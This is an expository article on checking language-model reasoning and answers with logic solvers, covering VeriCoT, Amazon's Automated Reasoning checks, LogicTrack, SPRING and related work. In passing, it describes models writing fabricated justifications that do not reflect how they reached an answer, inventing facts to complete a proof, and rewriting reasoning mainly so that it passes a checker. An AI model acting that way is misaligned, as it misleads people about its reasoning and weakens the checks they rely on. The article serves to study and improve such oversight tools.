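# Logical Consistency Checks on AI Reasoning: What They Show About Interpretability and Ethics, and Where They Fall Short

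## Logical consistency checks and what is claimed for them

A logical consistency check examines something an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a stretch of reasoning or a proposed action. A translator turns this output into formulas of symbolic logic, and a separate program tests whether the formulas are consistent with one another and with written rules. Most current work of this kind concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text by prediction and have no built-in procedure for establishing that one sentence follows from another. Researchers built rule-based reasoning programs and automatic theorem provers decades before these models existed, and those programs earned a reputation for being exact and easy to inspect. Some researchers and companies now hold that checking a model's output with such a tool makes the output exact and easy to inspect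 too. Some also hope to use these checks to keep AI systems within ethical limits.

Suppose a company has three rules about parental leave:

1. Anyone who works at least 35 hours a week is a full-time employee.
2. A full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave.
3. Nobody on a temporary contract is eligible for parental leave.

Rule 2 comes from *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide to a checking tool sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company. Rules 1 and 3 are additions for illustration. An employee tells her employer's chatbot that she works 38 hours a week and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes.

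Before a program can check that answer, someone has to translate the rules, the message and the answer into formulas. This is called formalization, or autoformalization when a language model does it. Rule 2 becomes "fullTime and months > 12 → eligible". The employee's message becomes two facts, hours = 38 and months = 18, and the chatbot's answer becomes the claim "eligible". The rules and the facts together are the premises.

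The formulas then go to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas is consistent, meaning that all of them could be true together. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, also handles numbers and other data types, so it can process a formula like "months > 12". The solver returns "sat" (short for satisfiable) for a consistent set, along with values that make every formula true, and "unsat" for an inconsistent one.

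A solver that checks whether an answer could be true alongside the rules can also check whether the answer follows from them. Premises entail a conclusion if there is no case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. So one gives the solver the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion. If it returns "unsat", no such case exists and the entailment holds. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the Z3 guide, describes the same method for proving a single formula, which is to show that its negation is unsatisfiable.

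For the employee above, the solver gets the three rules, hours = 38, months = 18 and "not eligible", the negation of the chatbot's answer. Rule 1 makes her full-time and rule 2 then makes her eligible, which contradicts "not eligible". The solver returns "unsat", so the premises entail the chatbot's answer.

Now let the chatbot give the same "yes" to other people. One works 20 hours a week on a temporary contract. Rule 3 rules out eligibility, so the premises contradict the answer. Another works 38 hours and does not mention length of service. With 18 months of service the answer would be right and with 6 months the rules would leave it open, so the answer is consistent with the premises without following from them. Two queries to the solver are enough to separate these cases, and the two queries have four possible outcomes:

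| Premises plus the answer | Premises plus the negated answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | entailed |
| unsat | sat | contradicted |
| sat | sat | consistent but not entailed |
| unsat | unsat | the premises contradict one another |

An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with the argument that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A solver would pass this argument because it is valid, and a solver does not check whether the premises are true. In the leave example, if the company changed rule 2 last month and nobody updated the formulas, the "yes" would still be entailed, but the argument would no longer be sound.

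Confusingly, "sound" also describes procedures. A checker is sound if it never approves something it should refuse. AWS means something close to this when it describes its validation step as mathematically sound, but it adds the condition that the translation must be correct. Translation can easily go wrong. If an employee writes "two years", the correct formula is months = 24. If the translator writes months = 2 instead, the solver makes no error but reports that eligibility does not follow.

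### When the premises contradict one another

The case in the last row of the table can break a checker. If an employee works 38 hours, has 18 months of service, and is on a temporary contract, rules 1 and 2 make her eligible but rule 3 makes her ineligible. The three rules are consistent on their own, because they can all be true in a company with no such employee. A test of the policy would therefore find no contradiction unless it included facts like hers.

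In classical logic, the standard logic that these solvers use, the damage does not stay with the question of her leave. From a contradiction, anything at all follows:

1. She is eligible. (From rules 1 and 2.)
2. She is not eligible. (From rule 3.)
3. Either she is eligible or the company owes her a yacht. (From line 1, since an "either/or" statement is true when one half is.)
4. The company owes her a yacht. (From lines 2 and 3, since line 2 removes the first half.)

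Logicians call this explosion. The derivation is usually named after the twentieth-century philosopher C. I. Lewis, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found it in the twelfth century. Paraconsistent logics block explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that to do this they must give up the inference in line 4, from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which looks harmless in ordinary use.

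A solver concludes even faster that the company owes her a yacht. It receives the premises plus "the company does not owe her a yacht" and returns "unsat", meaning that these statements cannot all be true. The premises already contradict each other without the added statement, but the solver returns the same output for a real entailment. With these premises, a checker that runs only the entailment query will therefore approve every answer and attach a proof to each. If it looks for contradictions first, it will reject every answer, which is safer but not much more useful.

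*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case in which contradictory hypotheses passed a check in a project that formalizes mathematical statements. The entry concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The project translated the formal version back into ordinary language, compared the result with the original, and judged the formalization faithful. Only a review of the proof showed that two of its hypotheses, one about whether the list of zeros was complete and one about their order, could not both be true. The project now replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the statement, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the program replaces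 the conclusion with "False" and tries to prove that.

A translator can also create the contradiction itself. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) presents a language model trained to reason by calling Z3. In one transcript, the model had to decide whether Rockie is a turtle. Z3 returned "sat" for both the claim and its negation, so the premises left the question open. The model then added a common-sense assumption, that nothing is both a rabbit and a turtle, after which both the claim and its negation appeared to be proved. It tested the enlarged premises alone, found them inconsistent, withdrew the assumption and answered "uncertain". If it had not also queried the negation, it would have had a machine-checked proof of a claim that the original premises leave open.

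So a careful checker tests the premises by themselves, or runs both queries and checks whether both return "unsat". Amazon's tool, for example, has a separate verdict, "impossible", for contradictory premises. Neither precaution catches every contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood, and that large stores of information easily pick up contradictions through data-entry errors or the merging of sources that disagree.

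### What exactly gets checked

"Verifying an AI" can mean checking the text a model writes, the answer or action it proposes, or the program that produces both.

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of this reasoning into formal logic and tests it against the earlier steps. If the translation is correct and the premises are consistent, such a check can establish at most that the written argument is valid, not that its premises are true.

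A check of the answer or action compares the result with rules, without examining how the model reached it. Actions can be checked before they are carried out. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this for tool calls, the commands through which a model operates other software, and tests each one against a reviewed policy, the trusted state of the system and the history of earlier steps. Such a check can guarantee that no call forbidden by the policy goes through. The guarantee is relative to the formal policy and the inputs that the checker trusts, and it requires a checker that can block calls. Amazon's tool, according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, only returns findings and leaves the customer's own software to decide whether to block, rewrite or ask a question.

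A proof about the program itself would be stronger than either, since it would cover every input in some range and not just the text or action at hand. Engineers call this verification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes it from validation. Verification ("did I build the system right?") checks whether the system meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must do or avoid, while validation ("did I build the right system?") checks whether the specification was what people needed. Proofs of this kind are mostly out of reach for the neural network inside a large language model. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026), who are strong advocates of formal methods, call the verification of arbitrary model internals unrealistic with current techniques. They suggest proving things about the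 parts around the network, such as interfaces, tool calls and memory operations. The proof in *LEANGUARD* is of that sort, since it covers the gate and holds for any model behind it.

### The two claims

Proponents argue that formalization makes a model's reasoning easier to inspect. Someone reading the reasoning as ordinary text has to judge every inference and guess at what was left out. After formalization, a solver checks the inferences, so the reader only has to assess a list of premises in ordinary words, each drawn from the question, a document or common sense. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of those premises, and can point to it. Feng and colleagues write that the premises "allow humans and systems to identify ungrounded or fallacious reasoning steps". AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* makes a similar claim for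 a commercial product, promising "mathematically verifiable explanations" that cite the rules behind a correct statement.

This claim has some merit. A human reader may well accept the chatbot's "yes" to the employee who never mentioned her length of service. The solver's two scenarios, one with 18 months of service and one with 6, make it clear that this premise is missing.

Drechsler and Plump, two computer scientists at the University of Bremen, make the ethical claim most boldly. They argue that training can strongly discourage a behaviour but still leave some probability that it occurs. A norm written as a formal constraint instead requires that the modeled system never reach a certain condition. For example, one rule requires prior authorization for every dangerous action: always (dangerous_action → authorized). A clever prompt may change what a language model tends to do, but it cannot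 make an unauthorized dangerous action satisfy that formula. If the system carries out only the actions that pass the check, the model's tendencies no longer matter. Others seek the same kind of guarantee through deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their claim is limited by the phrase "within the modeled system". Their reasoner works from a description in which something else has already marked actions as dangerous or harmless, manipulative or honest, so a formally correct decision can still be a bad one if that description is wrong. They also say that no proof of this kind shows that the chosen norms are right. Their framework rejects an action that breaks a strict rule whenever some alternative breaks none, and when every candidate breaks one, it reports that no admissible action exists. In that case, the strict rule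 holds only if the surrounding system actually stops and stopping is itself allowed.

A different weakness in the claim about inspection is that "interpretable" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person can follow the argument, or that the argument accurately describes the computation that produced the output. The second property is called faithfulness, and a clear argument can lack it entirely.

In older symbolic systems, there was little difference between a readable argument for an answer and a true account of how the system reached it. Barua, Das and colleagues, in *Symbolic Reasoning Methods in Neural Architectures and Large Language Models*, attribute the interpretability of these systems to their reliance on formal logic and deterministic computation. They describe how a program in the logic language Prolog proves B by proving each of the conditions from which B follows. The derivation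 is the computation, so printing it shows how the program reached its answer. Much of logic's reputation as a transparent method comes from these systems.

A language model with a solver attached is different because the solver receives only the model's text and the rules, with no information about the network's computation. Suppose one chatbot applies the leave rules, while another answers "yes" to any question about leave that contains a number above 12 and then composes a justification. Both write that 38 hours makes the employee full-time, that 18 months is more than 12, and that she is therefore eligible. The solver must return the same verdict for both because its inputs are identical.

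Some designs narrow the gap by using the language model only for translation and the solver to derive the answer. The derivation then accurately shows how the answer follows from the formulas, but it doesn't show how the network turned the employee's words into those formulas.

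## Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

The parental-leave example had one answer and three written rules. A chain of thought contains many claims, and most of them depend on something that nobody has written down as a rule, such as a fact in the question, a sentence in a document or a piece of common sense. VeriCoT, which Feng and colleagues built at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services, uses a language model to supply the missing premises along the way.

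VeriCoT keeps a list of established formulas, which is empty at the start, and takes the steps of the chain in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. It uses the symbols already in play and declares new ones where those are not enough. If this still fails after several attempts, the step counts as "untranslatable" and VeriCoT moves on.
2. Z3 tests whether the list contradicts the formula. If it does, the step counts as a "contradiction".
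3. Z3 tests whether the list entails the formula. If it does, the step joins the list.
4. If the list neither contradicts nor entails the formula, a language model proposes premises that would support it. VeriCoT translates these too and throws out any that contradict the list.
5. Z3 repeats the entailment test with the new premises added. If the formula now follows, the premises and the step join the list. If it does not, the step counts as "ungrounded".
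6. Optionally, a language model judges the premises. For a premise from a document, it decides whether the document supports it. For a premise from common sense, it decides whether the premise is acceptable in context.

A chain passes if every step follows from one consistent set of premises, so no chain can pass by explosion.

Feng and colleagues work through an example in which a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", ∀x means "for every x" and ∃y means "there is some y".

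| Step in the chain | Formula | Premise supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same formula, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x) | the same formula with "< 21" for "≤ 18", from the document |
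| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | none needed |

At the first step the list is empty, so nothing entails the formula. The language model finds the same statement in the question, so the premise is identical to the step. The second step needs a common-sense premise, because Z3 treats "age" and "birthYear" as two unconnected symbols. The premise is that Charlie's age in 2023 is at most 2023 − 2005, which is 18. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it entails the third step, which states the same rule for everyone up to 18. The fourth step follows from what is already on the list.

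Suppose the second step had instead been that Charlie is at most 15. The answer would still be correct, since anyone who is 15 or younger is under 21, so checking only the answer would miss the mistake. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise about ages, but this is wrong for the formula as printed. The premise only caps Charlie's age at 18, and a person who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the two statements are consistent. A contradiction would require the list to already contain a lower bound, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

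Without the lower bound, the false step triggers a search for premises that would support it. If the search finds none, the chain still fails, as it should, but with the step labeled ungrounded. But the language model could offer "Charlie is at most 15" as a premise. That statement is consistent with the list and entails the step, so only the judge could reject it.

In a similar case in one test run, the text described a few animals and included the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog." The model's chain included the unnecessary claim that the mouse eats the tiger and that there is no other case of one thing eating another. The text contradicts this, but VeriCoT reported the step as ungrounded because it had not collected the sentence about the rabbit as a premise. VeriCoT searches for premises that support a step but not for premises that refute it, so it finds a contradiction only when it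 has collected the refuting premise for some other reason.

### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, so the pass rates would probably differ with today's models. They used three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains questions about small artificial worlds like the one with the mouse and the tiger, and they used a version in which the stated facts and rules settle every question. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, along with abstracts of research papers. LegalBench-SARA contains questions about how US tax law applies to particular cases. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

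| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Chains that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among chains that pass (precision) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among all chains (task accuracy) | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers among chains that fail | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Most chains fail the check, including 85 out of 100 in tax law. Nearly four in five of those failing tax-law chains still end in the right answer, so a failure there is poor evidence that the answer is wrong. A chain can fail because a step has no support, or because of a harmless aside. One tax-law chain failed because it remarked that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's formulas cannot express possibility.

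How much a pass tells us about the answer depends heavily on the kind of question. On ProofWriter, chains that pass reach the right answer 94% of the time, and chains that fail do so 61% of the time. On BioASQ the figures are 84% and 80%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only about 86 passing chains. Feng and colleagues call the check a strong predictor of correct answers. Their results support this for artificial puzzles, where the text contains every fact the argument needs, but hardly at all for biomedical questions.

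Some chains that pass the check still end in wrong answers: roughly 11 of 181 on ProofWriter, 13 of 86 on BioASQ and 7 of 56 in tax law. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, VeriCoT cannot guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation is correct, and a mistake in either can let a wrong answer through.

Other checkers also gain reliability by verifying fewer answers. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have GPT-4 translate a whole problem and let the solver derive the answer, then test the translation on concrete examples. On law-school admission questions, their system verified only 21.7% of its answers. Of those, 94% matched the answer key, and all of them did after the researchers corrected errors in the key. On ProofWriter, it verified 75.2%. These problems come with nearly all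 their premises stated, so a verified answer depends much less on a language model's assumptions.

### The supply of premises

Almost all of VeriCoT's passes depend on premises the language model supplies. Feng and colleagues tested a version that generates no premises, and its pass rates were 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% in tax law (about two of 367 chains).

This creates a problem that better solvers cannot fix. Adding the premise "if everything on the list is true, then this step is true" makes any step follow, and the premise is consistent with the list unless the list contradicts the step. So the entailment test by itself can rule out only steps that the list contradicts. For all other steps, the result depends on which premises the language model proposes and which ones the judge accepts. The check on whether a step follows therefore becomes a language model's judgment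 of whether a premise is true.

In practice the language model is far from supplying whatever is needed, or more than 15% of the tax-law chains would have passed. "Ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure. The judge also approved most of the premises that VeriCoT generated:

| Share of premises that the judge approved | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document premises that the source supports | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
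| Common-sense premises that are acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Common-sense premises that the step needs | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

A language model rated premises that a language model had written, so the ratings would miss any mistake that both tend to make. Even if the ratings are correct, one in six common-sense premises was unacceptable in tax law. If the errors were independent, a chain that used four common-sense premises would have about an even chance of containing at least one unacceptable premise.

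Feng and colleagues accept that readers must still evaluate the premises, but they regard it as progress that readers no longer have to find them. One of their biomedical examples supports this view well. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, a type of channel in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. The model's chain included the claim that these channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and, two steps later, the claim that they let through large therapeutic polymers. A reader who doesn't know how heavy such polymers are could miss the conflict between these claims. VeriCoT added the premise that any such polymer weighs more than 1,000 daltons, which exposed the contradiction.

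The reply is convincing if someone competent reads the list. A biochemist can quickly assess the premise about polymers, and might object to the word "any". The list is less useful to a patient, and useless in an automated pipeline where nobody reads it. About a fifth of the common-sense premises were also unnecessary, which gives the reader more to assess.

### Using the verdicts as feedback

When a chain fails, the model can receive the list of errors and rewrite its reasoning. When Feng and colleagues tried this, pass rates rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% in tax law. Accuracy barely changed, going from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter, from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% in tax law. Precision fell by four points on ProofWriter and by one and a half in tax law, but rose by two on BioASQ.

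So the rewriting mostly made chains easier to verify. The tax-law chain passed after the model deleted the remark about jurisdiction, and the chain about the mouse passed after the model rephrased its excessive claim. Both edits improved the text, but the inference supporting the answer was already valid in each case and needed no repair. Adding the judge's opinions of the premises to the feedback made little difference, with pass rates of 60.6%, 36.9% and 23.0%.

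Researchers can also use the verdicts to select training data. Feng and colleagues had Claude write chains of thought and trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on those that passed. Its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly chosen chains left it at 47.3%. On BioASQ, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 79.7% with passing chains and to 78.5% with randomly chosen ones. This is probably because chains that pass have right answers more often, so selecting them removes some wrong answers from the training set. The method is useful when nobody knows the right answers. A further round of training on pairs of chains, one passing and one failing, raised the pass rate by about four points but barely changed accuracy.

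### Checking while the model is still writing

VeriCoT can check a chain only once it is finished, when a user may already have read a faulty step and later steps may rest on it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model produces it and sends the model back when a step scores badly. The model has to lay out every step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. Unlike in VeriCoT, the model doing the reasoning must therefore supply the missing premises itself, before the check. GPT-4o-mini translates each step for Z3 and judges the assumptions.

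The score of a step is λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the problem supports the premises, the assumptions are acceptable and everything is consistent, and otherwise 0. A premise taken from the question the model has to answer does not count as supported, which blocks the most obvious way of assuming the conclusion. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, 0 if they refute it or the translation fails, and a value in between if the solver can neither prove nor refute the conclusion. A step needs a score of at least 0.8 to pass. After two failed attempts, the model continues with the best-scoring candidate, so a finished chain can contain steps that failed.

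Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven mostly small models on eight sets of questions. On average, it raised the share of questions with both a right answer and a fully verified chain from 21.5% to 46.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 9.2% to 32.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Accuracy rose less, from 70.7% to 78.5% for GPT-4o-mini and by 0.2 to 4.3 points for the other six. LogicTrack selects steps by much the same test used to measure verification, which accounts for some of the increase in verified steps.

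A few results went the other way. On LogiQA, a set of logical reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%. On the tax-law questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of unverified steps rose from 55% to 68%. Better-verified reasoning and better answers often come together, but one can improve without the other.

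Hu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately on the tax-law questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 60.3% without LogicTrack, 71.0% with the fidelity score alone, 73.2% with the verification score alone and 73.2% with both. For Llama, the figures were 52.9%, 64.0%, 62.5% and 63.6%. Checking the premises therefore improved accuracy about as much as checking the inferences. The verification score made far more difference to the share of steps that passed.

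### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A solver can also audit models instead of correcting them. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 10,830 chains of thought from ten models and translated them for Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. Their system, MATP, first tests every step against the premises of the problem, then tests whether the correct steps alone entail the right answer. If they do, the chain contains a valid proof, even if it also contains some false steps. Otherwise, a model that gave the right answer may have reached it by luck.

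In one such case, GPT-3.5 had to judge the claim that Fiona is not big. It proved that Anne is big, but still gave the right answer about Fiona. In another, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 invented a fact that made its proof work. A test that scored only final answers would give both models full marks. Zheng and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy differed a good deal in how often their chains contained a proof. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial puzzles about made-up categories, more than 96% of the chains from the full DeepSeek-R1 were complete proofs with every step correct. Models without special training for reasoning, such as Llama-3.1-8B, often reached the right answer without a valid proof in the text.

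The prover was also much better at this than language models working alone. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and measured against those labels, MATP's step verdicts had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 94, 91 and 84 on the three question sets. GPT-4o, judging the same steps directly, scored between 45 and 50. Current models would probably narrow that gap.

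MATP never supplies a premise. This avoids VeriCoT's difficulty, but it means that a step relying on ordinary background knowledge counts as unproven. Zheng and colleagues see this on FOLIO, a set of problems that people wrote in natural English, where the number of apparently faulty steps rises for every model. Translation also fails more often on FOLIO, and MATP could not process 31.9% of its chains, compared with about 1% for the artificial sets. MATP detects many bad translations by comparing the prover's result with the known correct answer, and it retranslates when they disagree. This works on a benchmark but not on a question whose answer is unknown.

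A complete and valid proof in the text doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. In *NSF-CoT*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues address this by combining a logical check of each step with an estimate of which facts the model relied on when writing that step.

### Rewarding valid steps in training

If a solver can grade steps, it can also provide a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward for reasoning problems usually depends only on the final answer. If each valid step also earned a reward, a model could collect it by restating what it already knows. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SPRING, a method that rewards only steps that are both valid and new.

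In a puzzle with three houses in a row and one person in each, the clues are that Ann lives between Ben and Cal and that Ben does not live in house 3. "Ann lives in house 2" follows from the first clue and is new. "Ben does not live in house 2" is also valid, but it already follows from the previous step and the rule of one person per house, so it is not new and gets no credit. "Ben lives in house 1" requires the second clue and is new. In general, a step is new if it follows from the clues, does not follow from the earlier steps and the basic rules of the puzzle, and does not repeat a clue.

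The full reward has two parts:

- base = 0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · accuracy
- process = 0.40 · novelty + 0.30 · consistency − 0.15 · contradictions

"Parsed" and "format" reward output that the solver can read, and "consistency" rewards steps that are compatible with the final solution. The total reward is base + (0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy) · process. If each term runs from 0 to 1, the answer still counts for more than the reasoning, because a right answer whose steps earn nothing gets 0.85 and a wrong answer with ideal steps gets 0.60.

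Ali and colleagues trained four models on logic puzzles. The table gives the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles that each model solved completely. These puzzles resemble the one with the houses. The first column of results is for the better of two versions that received no reward for their steps.

| Model | Reward for answers only | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
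| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

For three of the four models, the solver's feedback without the novelty term gave worse results than no feedback on the steps. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed to solve a puzzle, it wrote 49 steps on average without the novelty term and 9 with it. Logic-LM, like LINC, is a 2023 method in which a language model translates the problem and a solver derives the answer. With the same four models, it solved between 13% and 23% of these puzzles.

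The premises are a weak point here too, because SPRING's solver grades the steps against the model's own translation of the clues. A model that misreads a clue can earn credit for valid deductions from the wrong premise. *Sequent-Prover*, the model from the previous section that learned to call Z3, was vulnerable to the same problem, and its developers partly addressed it by removing malformed and empty formalizations from the training data. SPRING gives no credit for steps if the translated clues contradict each other or allow more than one answer. The reward for accuracy also discourages misreadings, but only in training, where the right answer is available.

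Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, avoid the problem by using puzzles whose premises are already in formal logic. Each step must name the premises and earlier conclusions it relies on, and later steps may build on it only if the solver proves that it follows from those alone. A step, even a valid one, earns credit for a right answer only if the answer depends on it. The solver checks again improved the proofs more than the answers. On the hard puzzles, training Qwen3-8B without the checks lowered its accuracy from 92.6% to 90.3%, but lowered the rate at which its reasoning passed the strictest check from 90.2% to 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such puzzles leave out much of what makes ordinary reasoning difficult, including ambiguity and unstated background knowledge.

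## Checking answers against a written policy

VeriCoT has to find its premises while it checks. A company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds or parental leave has an easier task, because its rules are already written down. It can translate them into formal logic once, let people correct the translation, and check every answer against the result. Amazon's commercial tool, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), works this way. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by ARc's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the fullest account of it.

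### From document to verdict

ARc first turns the policy document into a policy model, which consists of variables and rules that connect them. Each variable has a type and a description in ordinary language. To build the policy model, ARc splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one. If the output contains a syntax error, the language model gets the error message and tries again. ARc then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, since the translations of two passages may use different names for one concept.

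People can optionally correct the policy model at this point. ARc warns them about contradictory rules and unused variables. It can display each rule in simple English built from templates, and it lets people test the model with questions whose correct verdicts they already know. The solver can also generate test cases.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and conclusions, using only the variables in the policy model. A solver compares the translations and gives each pair of premises and conclusion a confidence score. The score is the share of the translations that entail "if the premises, then the conclusion" without contradicting the premises. By default, all three must agree. ARc then returns the first of these verdicts that applies:

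| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |
| Translation ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold |
| No translations | The language models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | The policy and the premises entail that the conclusion is false |
| Valid | The policy and the premises entail the conclusion |
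| Satisfiable | The policy and the premises entail neither the conclusion nor its negation |

The last four verdicts are the possible outcomes of running two queries on the parental-leave example. ARc tests for "impossible" before "valid", so it cannot approve an answer by explosion, the principle that contradictory premises imply anything. It also explains each of these verdicts. For "satisfiable", it gives one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. For the others, it gives the rules that led to the verdict.

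### Can a senior visit the park for $35.40?

An and colleagues illustrate the tool with a policy on park admission:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission in credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%.
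- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount (40% or 25%) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $38.125 − $5.625 = $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash paid towards admission | $32.50 | $23.125 |
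| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Spending with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

With credits, the total is about six cents under her budget. ARc returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which she uses credits and one in which she doesn't. An and colleagues also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's answer. Both approved it, on the grounds that credits could not help because they reduce the discount.

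ARc's verdict is better than that, but still a little odd. The visitor is free to buy credits, so on this calculation the chatbot's "no" is wrong. But the solver treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, like the missing length of service in the leave example, so it reports that the answer depends on something unstated.

The calculation also depends on reading "final expense" as the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the admission price of $38.125 instead, it would come to $3.81, her total after credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot would be right. The wording allows either reading, so arithmetic can't show which one the park meant.

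### What a score of 99.4% measures

To test ARc, An and colleagues used questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under stated conditions. They made faulty answers from correct ones by removing a condition, reversing the claim or combining contradictory conditions. This gave them 563 cases, 377 that a checker should approve and 186 that it should not. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the policy models beforehand.

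ARc approved 179 answers, of which 169 were right and 10 were wrong. These counts give three very different scores:

- soundness score = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- precision = right approvals / all approvals = 169/179 = 94.4%
- recall = right approvals / all answers that deserved approval = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

The soundness score, the main reported figure, is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A refusal therefore never lowers it, and a checker that refuses everything scores 100%. A checker that approved everything in this test would still score 67%, since two thirds of the cases deserve approval. An and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors refusal, so they also report recall. Precision matters more to someone who has just received an approved answer, and about one approval in 18 was wrong, ten in all. A logically sound checker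 would have approved none of those ten.

The comparison with other methods looks different depending on which column one reads:

| Checker | Soundness score | Precision | Recall | Right approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 169 | 10 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 75 | 1 |
| Three language-model judgments, all must agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 366 | 30 |
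| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 622 | 49 |

An and colleagues set a target of 99% for the soundness score, and only ARc and LINC reached it. LINC, which pairs a language model with a theorem prover, wrongly approved one case but failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689.

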